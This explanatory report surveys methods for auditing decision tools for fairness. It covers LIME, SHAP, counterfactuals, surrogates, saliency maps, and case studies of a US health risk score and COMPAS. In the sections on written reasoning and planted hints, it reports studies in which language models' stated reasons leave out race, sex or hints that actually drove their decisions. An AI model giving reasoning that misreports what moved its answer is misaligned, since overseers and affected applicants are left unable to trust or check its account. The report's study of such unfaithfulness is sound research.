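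A counterfactual can save an auditor a lot of work under the right conditions. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied in *XAudit* how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to a particular input, such as a postcode. Without explanations, she could submit pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If one pair in 100 got different decisions, she would need about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. But if the model is a weighted sum with a threshold, one counterfactual is enough, provided it is the nearest one by straight-line distance. Its inputs then differ from the real applicant's in proportion to the model's weights. In the loan example, income and rating both change by 0.1, so the lender uses both and weights them equally.

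Auditing with counterfactuals works only if the provider is truthful and lets every input change. If a lender holds postcodes fixed, the counterfactual won't change the postcode, and the auditor will conclude that the model ignores it even if it doesn't. Yadav and colleagues also chose to test sensitivity to an input rather than demographic parity, which depends on who applies.

### A simple model of the whole tool

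The explanations so far concern one applicant at a time. A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates the whole tool. The analyst collects the tool's outputs for many applicants, then trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to predict them. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) scores the tree by how often it agrees with the original model on cases not used to build the tree. The analyst needs only black-box access and a realistic set of applicants.

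For the loan model, a tree with one question, which approves applicants whose postcode rating is 1 and refuses the rest, matches the lender's decision on every applicant in the records. The tree does not use income, so it would refuse someone with an income of 1.0 in a zero-rated area. The lender would approve that person, but no such person has applied. If the analyst gave the surrogate a column for race, a tree that approved group A and refused group B would match the decisions equally well, even though the lender's formula contains no such rule.

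In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) made their decision trees more accurate by generating additional cases and running the model on them. They extracted a tree from a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted diabetes risk. The tree pointed to a causal problem, which a physician then confirmed. An auditor deciding where to look in a large model might reasonably start with this method, because it covers all the applicants at once.

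A surrogate is trained on the tool's outputs, not on what later happened to the applicants. *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) points out that the original model's accuracy plays no part in the fitting. A tree could match the lender's decisions perfectly even if everyone in group B would have repaid.

### Heatmaps for images

A medical image has too many pixels for a readable list of what each one contributed, so researchers often display an explanation as a picture. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced a saliency map for neural networks that classify images. The map is based on the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to that pixel. The largest gradients, whether positive or negative, appear brightest. One backward pass through the network computes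 all the gradients, but the analyst needs white-box access or someone who will run the calculation for her.

In the loan model, the gradient is 0.5 for income and 0.5 for postcode rating for every applicant. A gradient-based saliency map would therefore show the same two equally bright points for an approved applicant from group A and a refused one from group B. The map shows which inputs the score is sensitive to, but not what made the score high or low.

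Maps of single pixels also tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a common alternative, Grad-CAM, which uses one of the network's later layers. Each channel in that layer is a coarse grid that records where in the image some learned pattern appears. The analyst averages the gradients for each channel to see how much it matters to the class, sums the channels weighted by those averages, and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heatmap, which software enlarges to fit over the original image.

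If a pneumonia classifier relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, a good heatmap would probably highlight that corner. An auditor would have more trouble spotting reliance on traces of a portable X-ray machine, which might be spread over the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar limit of LIME, which explains a model's output by hiding patches of the image and so can't show that a model called a photograph "retro" because of its overall sepia tint.

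### Written reasoning

A language model assessing a loan application can write out its reasoning before it gives a decision, or supply reasons afterwards. For the man in group B, it might write that his income is adequate but borrowers in his area often default. This is the easiest kind of explanation to obtain, and anyone can read it. The summaries that Manatal and Talenteria gave recruiters were also written explanations.

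LIME and SHAP calculate each input's effect from the model's outputs. A language model generates its reasoning the same way it generates any other text, without calculating these effects. A sentence about an applicant's postcode therefore does not establish how much the decision would change if the applicant lived elsewhere. An auditor can find that out by changing the postcode on the application and submitting it again.

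*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used such tests to look for factors that shifted a model's decisions but did not appear in its reasoning. On loan applications, five models favoured women without mentioning sex. Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured applicants from racial or ethnic minorities. Auditors also can't reliably detect bias by looking for prejudiced remarks in the reasoning. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the written reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers, with correlations mostly below 0.6. Written reasoning may still suggest factors to test.

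### What an auditor gets from each method

Users of explanation software often have to compare groups themselves. Alikhademi, Drobina and colleagues (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, checked four tools for features that could help find bias: LIME, IBM's AI Explainability 360, the importance scores of a random forest, and the coefficients of a logistic regression. Only IBM's toolkit could compare accuracy between groups. None let users mark an attribute such as race as sensitive and examine its effect on the model's performance.

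An auditor could add those comparisons, but she would need the applicants' race and repayment outcomes, which the explanations do not contain. The table gives each method's result for the refused man. Here SHAP uses all applicants as the baseline, and the counterfactual holds the postcode fixed.

| Method | Access needed | What it states | What it leaves unsaid about error rates and groups |
|---|---|---|---|
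| LIME | Black-box | Near this applicant, income and postcode rating have equal weight | Whether he would have repaid; whether the weights are the same for other people; who lives in which postcode |
| SHAP | Black-box, plus data on a reference group | Income added 0.10 to the average score and postcode subtracted 0.25 | Whether the low score was a mistake; that the postcode rating separates the two groups exactly |
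| Counterfactual | Black-box, though gradients speed up the search | With an income of 1.0, he would have been approved | Whether refusing him was an error; that group A applicants with half his income were approved |
| Global surrogate | Black-box, plus a realistic set of applicants | The lender approves people whose postcode rating is 1 | How often approved applicants default or refused ones would have repaid; each group's approval rate, unless the analyst adds race |
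| Saliency map | White-box, or gradients supplied by the provider | The score is equally sensitive to income and postcode rating | Whether the score predicts repayment; any difference between the groups, since the map is the same for everyone |
| Written reasoning | The text that the model produces | His income is adequate, but borrowers in his area often default | How often such reasoning leads to wrong decisions; whether an unmentioned trait, such as race, changed the result |

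## Do explanations report what the model did?

In the loan example, anyone could check an explanation against the lender's two-term formula, but an auditor of a large neural network has nothing so simple to compare it with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing something that ought to alter the explanation and seeing whether it does. Most of this work assumes that the person producing the explanation is honestly trying to get it right.

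### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they made heatmaps for a trained image classifier, then replaced its weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time from the output back to the input, and made new heatmaps at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained another network on them. This network memorised the shuffled labels of over 95% of its training images but did no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

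Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its map of the bird stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Such a map would outline the hospital's marker on a chest X-ray whether or not the pneumonia classifier relied on the marker.

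Two of the methods that gave mixed results multiply the gradients by the pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in the map. The bird could still be seen after several blocks of weights had been randomized, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

The tests are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the first test to a new type of image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after. But passing proves only that a map depends on the model, and the map could still highlight the wrong part of the image.

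Explanations of tabular data can have a similar problem. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. They found the two classifiers' SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

### Methods that disagree

Two explanation methods can both depend on the model and still explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees expected the methods to pick out the same leading inputs, in the same order and with the same sign, but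 not to produce matching numbers, since LIME and SHAP measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into scores. Suppose one method ranks income, debt and age highest, in that order, and another ranks debt, income and postcode highest. Feature agreement is 0.67 because the lists share two of their three inputs, but rank agreement is 0 because no input holds the same place in both.

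They then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods on models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. On a classifier of news stories, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. Agreement was sometimes high, as with photographs divided into large patches, where the LIME and SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.90. For two of the gradient methods, which rank single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

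Disagreement between explanations does not prove that either method is unfaithful, because two methods can disagree and both be correct. For the refused man in the loan example, LIME gave the postcode rating a weight of +0.5 and SHAP gave it a contribution of −0.25. The signs conflict by Krishna and colleagues' measure, but LIME's is positive because a better rating would raise his score, and SHAP's is negative because his actual rating is below average. However, someone who reads both numbers as "the effect of the postcode" will misunderstand at least one of them.

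In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and a method that multiplies gradients by inputs in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for an auditor, because if a model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look less plausible than an unfaithful one.

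Krishna and colleagues report that, of only 14 people who answered, 12 (86%) described either a personal rule of thumb or no way at all to resolve such conflicts at work. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

One response, proposed in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train the model itself so that different explanation methods give similar results, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so an auditor would still need to test the explanations.

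### What the impossibility theorems rule out

An auditor who sees a SHAP value for income may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score, or whether it would matter at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, the auditor cannot reliably tell either from the SHAP value alone.

Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real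 case.

The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- **The data.** The input can vary continuously around the case in question, and some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
- **The model.** It comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple bends and slopes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

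A model with one input, income, shows why the result holds. Suppose it gives an applicant a score of 0.40 and the average score is 0.55. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be −0.15. As long as his score and the average stay the same, so does the attribution, whether people who earn slightly more than he does score higher or lower. The argument for models with more inputs is longer but works the same way. By changing a flexible model's scores for people very unlike the applicant, someone can give an input any attribution without altering how the model scores people similar to him.

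Now suppose the auditor adopts some rule for turning attributions into conclusions, such as "a positive value means that more income helps". Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by its sensitivity and specificity. Here, these are its chances of being right about models in which more income helps and about models in which it hurts, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Their theorem is that

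sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1 (0.5 + 0.5). So, by the theorem, no rule that uses only these attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing across the whole family of models.

The theorem does not make SHAP values false. The figure of −0.15 is the correct difference between the applicant's score and the average. The theorem also does not apply to simple models. In the loan formula, the man's postcode rating was 0.5 below average and contributed −0.25. An auditor who knows that the formula is a weighted sum can divide −0.25 by −0.5 to recover the weight of 0.5. She has no equivalent calculation for a neural network.

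The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the actual change in output with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

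The dependable alternative is to change the input and query the model again. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, and that the output never changes faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random queries give her a 92% chance of detecting such an effect, with no false alarms. The number of queries rises steeply if she has to vary several inputs together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

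### When the provider would rather not be challenged

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. A company debugging its own model wants the most informative explanation it can get. A bank that has refused a loan has no such incentive, because the customer may use the explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory.

The bank can protect itself without lying, because it chooses the explanation method and its settings, the reference group and the model, and many of the options are defensible. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. They also compared two models of a diabetes dataset that agreed on 94% of their predictions, and found that the SHAP explanations differed even for a case on which the models agreed. Changing the reference group can also shift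 the attributions, as it did in the loan example.

Any of these choices might be reasonable. An applicant who suspects that the bank picked the least embarrassing explanation cannot insist on the correct one, because no single explanation is correct. Tests such as Adebayo and colleagues' can eliminate methods that ignore the model, but many remain. Bordt and colleagues argue that choosing among them is like asking which of two ways of clustering data is the true one.

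Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a company can give an unfair model an explanation that makes it look fair, a practice they called fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that post-hoc explanation methods cannot certify that a model's decision process is fair.

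Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner has little use for the bank's explanations. Even to check whether the explanations match the model, she has to be able to query it, and if she can do that, she might as well test its decisions directly, using applicants and fairness measures she chooses.

This argument is convincing if the auditor already knows what to test. If she doesn't, even an imperfect explanation can help her find a fault. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier relied on words such as "Posting". LIME highlighted the word, and a count of training examples confirmed the shortcut. That count would have been just as valid if LIME had exaggerated the word's influence.

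Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations help with debugging, and they object mainly to letting the provider choose them. An auditor with black-box access can run LIME herself, with her own settings, and treat the results as suggestions, but she cannot clear a model just because those results look harmless.

### What language models leave out

A language model can write out its reasons, so the provider does not have to choose an explanation method. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether those reasons reveal the influence of race or sex on hiring decisions. They used résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

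With short, simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, location and description of its culture. When they asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across the experiments, the models consistently favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points.

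Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, in conditions where the decisions were measurably biased. They found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision reversed when the name changed, and the reasoning never acknowledged this. Chance may have caused some of the reversals, but it would not explain the 10-to-11-point gap.

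Other models' explanations have sometimes revealed more. *Biases in the Blind Spot* looked for biases that go unmentioned in models' explanations, and its hiring test had to exclude some effects of race and gender because the explanations mentioned them. Such a mention gives an auditor a useful lead, but she can infer very little from its absence.

Asking for reasons can also change the decision. In Karvonen and Marks' test with Meta's details, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés written for Singapore and found that asking for explanations may amplify bias. If an employer's software asks only for a score, an auditor who adds a request for reasons may be testing a different tool.

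### Planted hints

Researchers have measured disclosure more precisely by asking a model a multiple-choice exam question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Models trained to reason at length do better on this test than earlier ones. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 (cited in *Lie to Me*, Young 2026).

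Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models with downloadable weights. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. The models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when the prompt claimed that someone had obtained the answer without authorisation, but only 35.5% of the time when it claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

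These rates depend heavily on how researchers count an acknowledgement. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young attributes partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The higher score does not show that the model improved.

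A recruiter who sees only the model's final answer may learn much less than these rates suggest. By a rougher keyword count, mentions of the hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Hiring may be a harder case than exam questions because a candidate's name is a less obvious thing to mention than an exam hint. Karvonen and Marks suggest another reason, which is that a model may need its written steps to solve a difficult problem but can judge a résumé without them and then produce plausible reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions with no hints added, including in reasoning models.

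An auditor does not need a model's reasons to measure its bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked each of 14 models for one-word decisions on 24,024 pairs of applications. They found that the direction of racial and gender bias had reversed between generations of models. An employer that switches to a newer model therefore cannot assume that an audit of the old one still applies.

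### Looking at the activations instead

Karvonen and Marks also tried to find the influence of race and sex inside the model. They gave it example texts about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations tend to vary with race. They then adjusted each activation v as the model read a résumé:

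v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the race direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The adjustment sets every candidate's position to b and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex.

In four open models, this reduced gaps of up to 11 percentage points to less than 2.5, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the résumé gave no name but mentioned an alumni group at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory. Removing names would not have prevented that bias. Most of the models lost little general ability. On a standard test of knowledge, their scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

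Karvonen and Marks shrank the gap by editing the models' activations. This is much better evidence that race affects decisions than detecting race inside the models would be. In this respect, examining the models' internals worked better than reading their stated reasons. The comparison is indirect, however, because the activations they edited were from open models, while the written reasoning they checked was from commercial ones.

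They had also already found the bias by changing names and comparing decisions. Looking inside the model helped them locate and reduce it, but an auditor would need white-box access to do the same. The auditor would also have to know which trait to look for, because finding the race direction requires examples already sorted by race. That direction would not reveal that a model was rejecting people because of the typeface on their CVs.

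## If an explanation is true, does it show whether the tool is fair?

Suppose the lender's explanations are perfectly faithful. The refused man from group B learns, reliably, that his postcode took 0.25 points off the average score. He still does not know that everyone in group A has the highest postcode rating and everyone in group B the lowest, because that is a fact about other people. He also can't tell from the figure whether a lender ought to use postcodes at all.

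### What a true explanation leaves out

An explanation of a refusal concerns one applicant, whereas most fairness measures compare rates between groups of applicants. The explanation "Your income was too low" can be true whether the lender refuses 5% of the applicant's group or 95%. Even with a correct explanation for every applicant, an auditor would have to count the decisions to find each group's approval rate, and she could do that without the explanations.

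Learning that race had no influence on the score also doesn't settle much about whether the tool is fair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 175 articles and found that some treated a low importance score for a protected trait as a guarantee of equal approval rates. Low importance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates. The lender's formula ignores race, yet it approves everyone in group A and no one in group B. If the lender added 0.5 points to the score of everyone in group B, race would strongly influence the score, but the lender would approve everyone in both groups.

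An auditor who checks where each group lives will find that the postcode is a proxy, but she still has to decide whether the lender may use it. Suppose people in the zero-rated area do default more often, because a large local employer closed. One person might think the lender is entitled to avoid the risk. Another might object that this penalises people for a misfortune they did not cause, in a district where earlier discrimination confined their families. Both can accept the same explanation of what the tool does and still disagree about whether it should use postcodes.

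Deck and colleagues found that much of the research never states what standard of fairness it uses. Some articles call an algorithm fair if it does not explicitly use protected traits, which assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. Ignoring a trait can also do harm. For example, students whose families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts may get higher marks in an entrance exam, so the same mark can predict different college results for different groups. A model that considers group membership may then judge applicants more accurately and fairly than one that does not.

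### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They rely on commercial risk scores to find these patients, and by industry estimates such scores cover about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital.

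Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, whom they followed from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's risk score with the patient's health over the following year, measured by diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results, and with the cost of care. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

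At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

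The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, which recorded age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and hospitals treated the result as a measure of need.

The tool predicted spending about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the reasons, a tool that predicts spending correctly will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

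Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart failure. One saw specialists regularly and cost her insurer $12,000 last year. The other could rarely get away from work and cost $7,000. The tool correctly predicts that the second patient will cost less again next year, and SHAP correctly shows that her low past spending reduced her score. Past costs, diagnoses and medications all seem reasonable to use when judging who needs care. A doctor might question the costs, but removing them from the inputs would not reliably correct the second patient's score, because the model would still predict spending from the other inputs.

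The researchers showed how much the label mattered by training three models of their own. All three used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted.

| Label | Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
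| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and the model still predicted costs fairly well.

Obermeyer and colleagues could make this discovery because they had the tool's inputs and scores, knew its label, and could link each patient to later health records. They needed the health records because an auditor with only scores and costs would have found the tool well calibrated. They did not need the model's weights or the manufacturer's permission, and they contacted the company only after finishing the analysis.

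The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors at the hospital had corrected very little of the bias, even though they saw details from each patient's records as well as the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, 26.9% would have been Black.

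### The COMPAS dispute

Most people would agree that a programme for the sickest patients should select by illness, so the health study had an obvious standard. There was no agreed standard in the dispute over COMPAS, the tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, derived its scores, from 1 to 10, from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Through a public records request, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) kept only those assessed before trial and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

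A false positive here is someone whom COMPAS rated as higher risk but the police did not arrest again. This error harms the defendant, whereas a false positive in the loan audit benefited the applicant. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated as higher risk who reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: higher-risk ratings among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
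| False negative rate: low-risk ratings among those who did | 28% | 48% |
| PPV: reoffending among those rated as higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to get a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk.

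Northpointe replied that the fair comparison is between people with the same rating. A judge sees the score before anyone knows who will reoffend, and so needs a higher-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard, since the predictive values differed by only 4 percentage points.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the two-year dataset had left too many reoffenders in it, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it lowers the share of defendants rated as higher risk who reoffended from 61% to about 52%, by rough calculation. Both sides also used arrests to measure reoffending, and arrests partly reflect police decisions about where and whom to arrest.

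According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed the basics of its formula, which included education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. Publishing them would have helped defendants check their own scores, though it would not have settled the argument over whether the tool was fair. Both sides calculated their figures from scores and arrests, and nobody can determine from a formula which figures matter more.

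### Why both sets of figures held

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each person it flags correctly, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, that is 0.4/0.6, or two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

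FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table uses 1,000 people in each group, with PPV and TPR both equal to 0.6.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
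| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The same formula explains the COMPAS figures. Reoffending rates calculated from ProPublica's percentages are roughly 52% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With these rates and similar predictive values for both groups, COMPAS could have had equal false positive rates only by detecting a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White ones.

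In the invented example, suppose a designer insists on a PPV of 0.6 in both groups and also wants equal false positive rates. The designer can't raise the second group's false positive rate to 0.40, because it would reach only 0.29 even if the tool flagged every reoffender in that group. The designer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.17, but the tool would then flag only 26% of that group's reoffenders, compared with 60% of the other's.

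The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never wrongly flags anyone. Otherwise it applies equally to a neural network, a simple scorecard and a human judge, because the formula doesn't depend on how the decision is made. Popoola and Sheppard credit the general result to 2017 work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which a single model cannot satisfy at the same time.

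Someone therefore has to choose a fairness measure, and each one takes something for granted. In an article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus consider a lender that approves the same share of good borrowers with and without disabilities, so its false negative rates are equal for the two groups. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will have the income to become good borrowers, and the measure does not account for this.

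The same COMPAS score also meant a different risk of reoffending for men and women. An estimated 61.2% of men rated high risk (8 or above) reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. An explanation might truthfully report that a defendant's sex had no effect on her score. Someone who thinks a score should mean the same for everyone would say the tool was unfair because it ignored sex.

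Explaining the measures better may not produce agreement either. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who better understood demographic parity tended to like it less.

### The case for explanations

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in the 175 articles they reviewed into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help achieve fairness. Three others are that explanations let people measure unfairness, trace its sources or reduce it. The rest are that explanations help people judge whether a tool is fair, make its decisions seem fairer, and help people build their own ideas of fairness into it. Many of the claims were vague, stated no standard of fairness or went beyond what explanation methods can do. Deck and colleagues still regard explanations as one useful tool among many.

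Explanations are most clearly useful to a person who wants to contest a decision. If a man's credit file contains somebody else's debt, an explanation that names the debt tells him what to correct, which error rates by group cannot do. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. When Larson and colleagues checked a random sample of 400 of their own matches between COMPAS scores and criminal records, they found errors in 3.75%, because officials had entered some names or birth dates wrongly. A defendant whose score was based on a mismatched record would need to see which arrests had counted against him. He would also need someone with the power to change the score. Deck and colleagues note that making decisions correctable requires an appeal process as well as an explanation.

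Defenders can also point to unfairness that doesn't show up in approval rates. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The lender approves both, but its model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more for income. Approval rates for the two groups might be equal, but if both applicants borrowed more, the one penalised more for debt could be refused first. Faithful explanations would show that the model weighs debt and income differently for the two applicants.

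Counterfactual explanations can also reveal whether refused applicants in one group must change more than those in another to be approved. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of men and 30% of women, but the typical refused man needs another £2,000 of income and the typical refused woman another £6,000. The impact ratio is 1, so an auditor who looked only at approvals would find no difference between men and women. Deck and colleagues think measuring these required changes could help assess fairness more fully, although they cite work showing that a provider can manipulate counterfactuals to hide the gap.

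Explanations can also prompt a better investigation. Alikhademi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict COMPAS ratings from ProPublica's data, with race among the inputs. Being under 25 and being African American had the largest coefficients towards a high-risk rating. The researchers hope such a result would encourage most users to look further into bias, but warn that users could still overlook proxies or imbalanced data. The coefficient for race would be a good reason to investigate, but it would not prove that COMPAS itself used race. Their model only imitated COMPAS's ratings, and race could stand in for answers to COMPAS questions that were not among the model's inputs.

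### Explanations that fit some groups better

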